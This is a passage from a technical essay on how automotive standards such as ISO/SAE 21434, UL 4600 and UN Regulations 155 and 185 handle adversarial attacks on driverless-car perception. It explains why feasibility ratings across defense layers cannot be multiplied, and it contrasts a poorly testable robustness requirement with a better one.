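Both columns describe the same car and the same pattern. Breier and Hou found similar swings for attacks on vehicle electronics. One attack could get any of the four ratings, depending on what was already public and who the attacker was. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), an attack that no longer needed inside knowledge lost 13 points and moved up two ratings. Smart card evaluators avoid part of this problem by scoring the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate the two.

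The simplest of the standard's three methods considers only where the attacker acts from. It rates network attacks high and attacks that need physical access very low. A pattern on a van fits this scale badly, because the attacker is on the road but never touches the car. Analysts also have little precedent to follow. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) cites one study that applied this kind of analysis to attacks on traffic signs, and another that rated attacks across the driving system but did not complete a full analysis.

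### Why ratings can't be multiplied

A feasibility rating measures the effort an attack takes, so the ratings for two layers can't be multiplied like independent probabilities. Suppose the analyst gives an attack on the camera 11 points: 4 for up to a month's work, 6 for an expert and 1 for an easy opportunity. An attack on the radar brake gets the same 11 points plus 4 for specialized equipment, or 15. Multiplying 11 by 15 gives 165, which has no meaning on this scale. Adding them gives 26, which rates as very low feasibility but counts the same expert twice.

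The joint attack needs its own rating. If the expert can design one object that defeats both layers within the month, the joint attack also scores 15 and its feasibility is medium. If the work takes three months, the time score rises from 4 to 17, which brings the total to 28 and makes the feasibility very low. The analyst can't determine which result is right from the separate ratings, because it depends on whether one search can solve both problems.

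The ratings couldn't be multiplied across layers even if each were translated into a probability. If "low" meant a 1% chance that somebody attacks a given layer this year, the chance of attacks on two layers wouldn't be 1% of 1%, because someone who wants the car to hit the van will attack whichever layers stand in the way.

ISO/SAE 21434 includes an example formula for risk, *R* = 1 + *I* × *F*, where *I* and *F* are numbers assigned to the impact and feasibility ratings. A company uses the result to rank risks and decide which to treat first. The result isn't the probability of a crash, and the formula doesn't describe whether two layers fail together.

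Analysts have rules for combining feasibility ratings. If several paths lead to the same harm, the standard's example is to use the rating of the most feasible one, which fits an attacker who can choose among them. For a path with several steps, *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) uses the rating of the hardest step. Rating a stack of defenses this way would leave out both the added work of defeating the easier layers and the difficulty of defeating all the layers with one object.

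### Safety cases and the UN rules

A *safety case* can combine the two kinds of evidence. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. UL 4600 is a standard for building and evaluating such arguments for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its most recent edition is the third, from March 2023. A claim about attacks fits this format if the company includes the attacker in the environment it specifies. A safety case can still be weak if it relies on a false independence assumption.

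Carmakers must comply with UN regulations to sell cars in countries that apply them. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle. According to Breier and Hou, it lists threats such as stolen cryptographic keys, debug ports left open after development and tampering with electronic hardware. Those threats concern the car's own electronics, so a manufacturer that considers only such examples could overlook an adversarial pattern on someone else's van.

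The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to implement through their own rulemaking. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), manufacturers must provide a safety case, test the cars in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them after launch.

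The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, covers type approval and isn't in force yet. In its notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

### A poor requirement and a better one

Suppose a company has to divide the job of resisting attacks between its neural detector and its vehicle-level measures. It might write this requirement:

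> The neural detector and the vehicle-level measures shall each resist 99% of adversarial attacks. Fewer than 1 attack in 10,000 shall therefore cause a collision.

Nobody can test this properly, because it doesn't specify which attacks count or what the attacker can do. A supplier could meet each 99% by testing its layer against old patterns that could never have defeated it. The "therefore" also depends on the vehicle-level measures working just as well when the detector has failed.

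A better version, also invented, could read:

> The attacker has an expert, a copy of the car's software and one month, including five days on a test track. The attacker may attach one printed sheet and one rigid panel, each up to a square metre and of any material, to a stationary van, but may not touch the car. Under the strongest attack that independent testers find within these limits, the car shall hit the van on fewer than 1% of approaches at 72 km/h, shown with 95% confidence. The neural detector (the camera and LiDAR networks) shall fail to warn in time on at most 50% of approaches. The vehicle-level measures (the tracker, the consistency checks and an emergency brake with its own radar) shall fail on at most 2% of the approaches on which the detector has failed. The company shall list every sensor, dataset, labelling model, power supply and software component that the detector and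 the vehicle-level measures share. It shall also show that a missed detection cannot block the radar brake, explain physically why the sheet and panel cannot hide the van from the radar, and record the results of both parts on every approach.

Multiplying is correct here because the 2% is the failure rate when the detector has already failed, and 50% of 2% is the permitted 1%. One test can check both limits. If 300 independent approaches produce no collision, that is enough to support the 1% limit, and if the detector failed on 150 of them, it is also enough to support the 2% limit.

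The 50% figure is deliberately lenient on the detector, because retraining in Zhu and colleagues' experiments reduced their attack's success rate only to about that level. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the radar brake. A car with the radar from their road tests would probably fail this requirement, since foil-covered boards completely hid the target vehicle from that radar. The same car might easily pass the poor version of the requirement if the tests used only camera patterns.

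The attacker's limits also connect the requirement to ISO/SAE 21434, under which an analyst might give this attacker 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 7 for confidential knowledge, 1 for opportunity and 4 for equipment. The total is 22, which corresponds to low feasibility. A companion specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, introduces a *targeted attack feasibility*, the rating a company wants to reach once its defenses are in place. It was still awaiting publication when Breier and Hou wrote in October 2026. A company could use such a target to specify how much effort an attack should take, but it would still need the 1% limit to specify how often the car may crash.

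### Who would check it

A functional-safety assessor could check the list of shared components and the claim that a missed detection can't block the brake. SOTIF engineers would have to review the physical argument about the radar, because an assessor who looks only for faults has no reason to question a radar that works as designed.

On the security side, ISO is preparing a second edition of ISO/DTS 5112, its guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering. The draft was in the approval phase. These audits examine how an organization manages security, so a company could pass one without anyone having tried to hide a van from its cars' perception systems. The requirement should therefore also include a separate team of attackers who don't report to the engineers who built the stack.

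The approval authority would receive the security risk assessment under Regulation No. 155 and, once it applies, the safety case under Regulation No. 185. If different reviewers handle the two files, each may assume the other has checked the joint failure limit. The company should therefore include the attack results and the approach-by-approach records in the safety case itself, and make one person responsible for both analyses.
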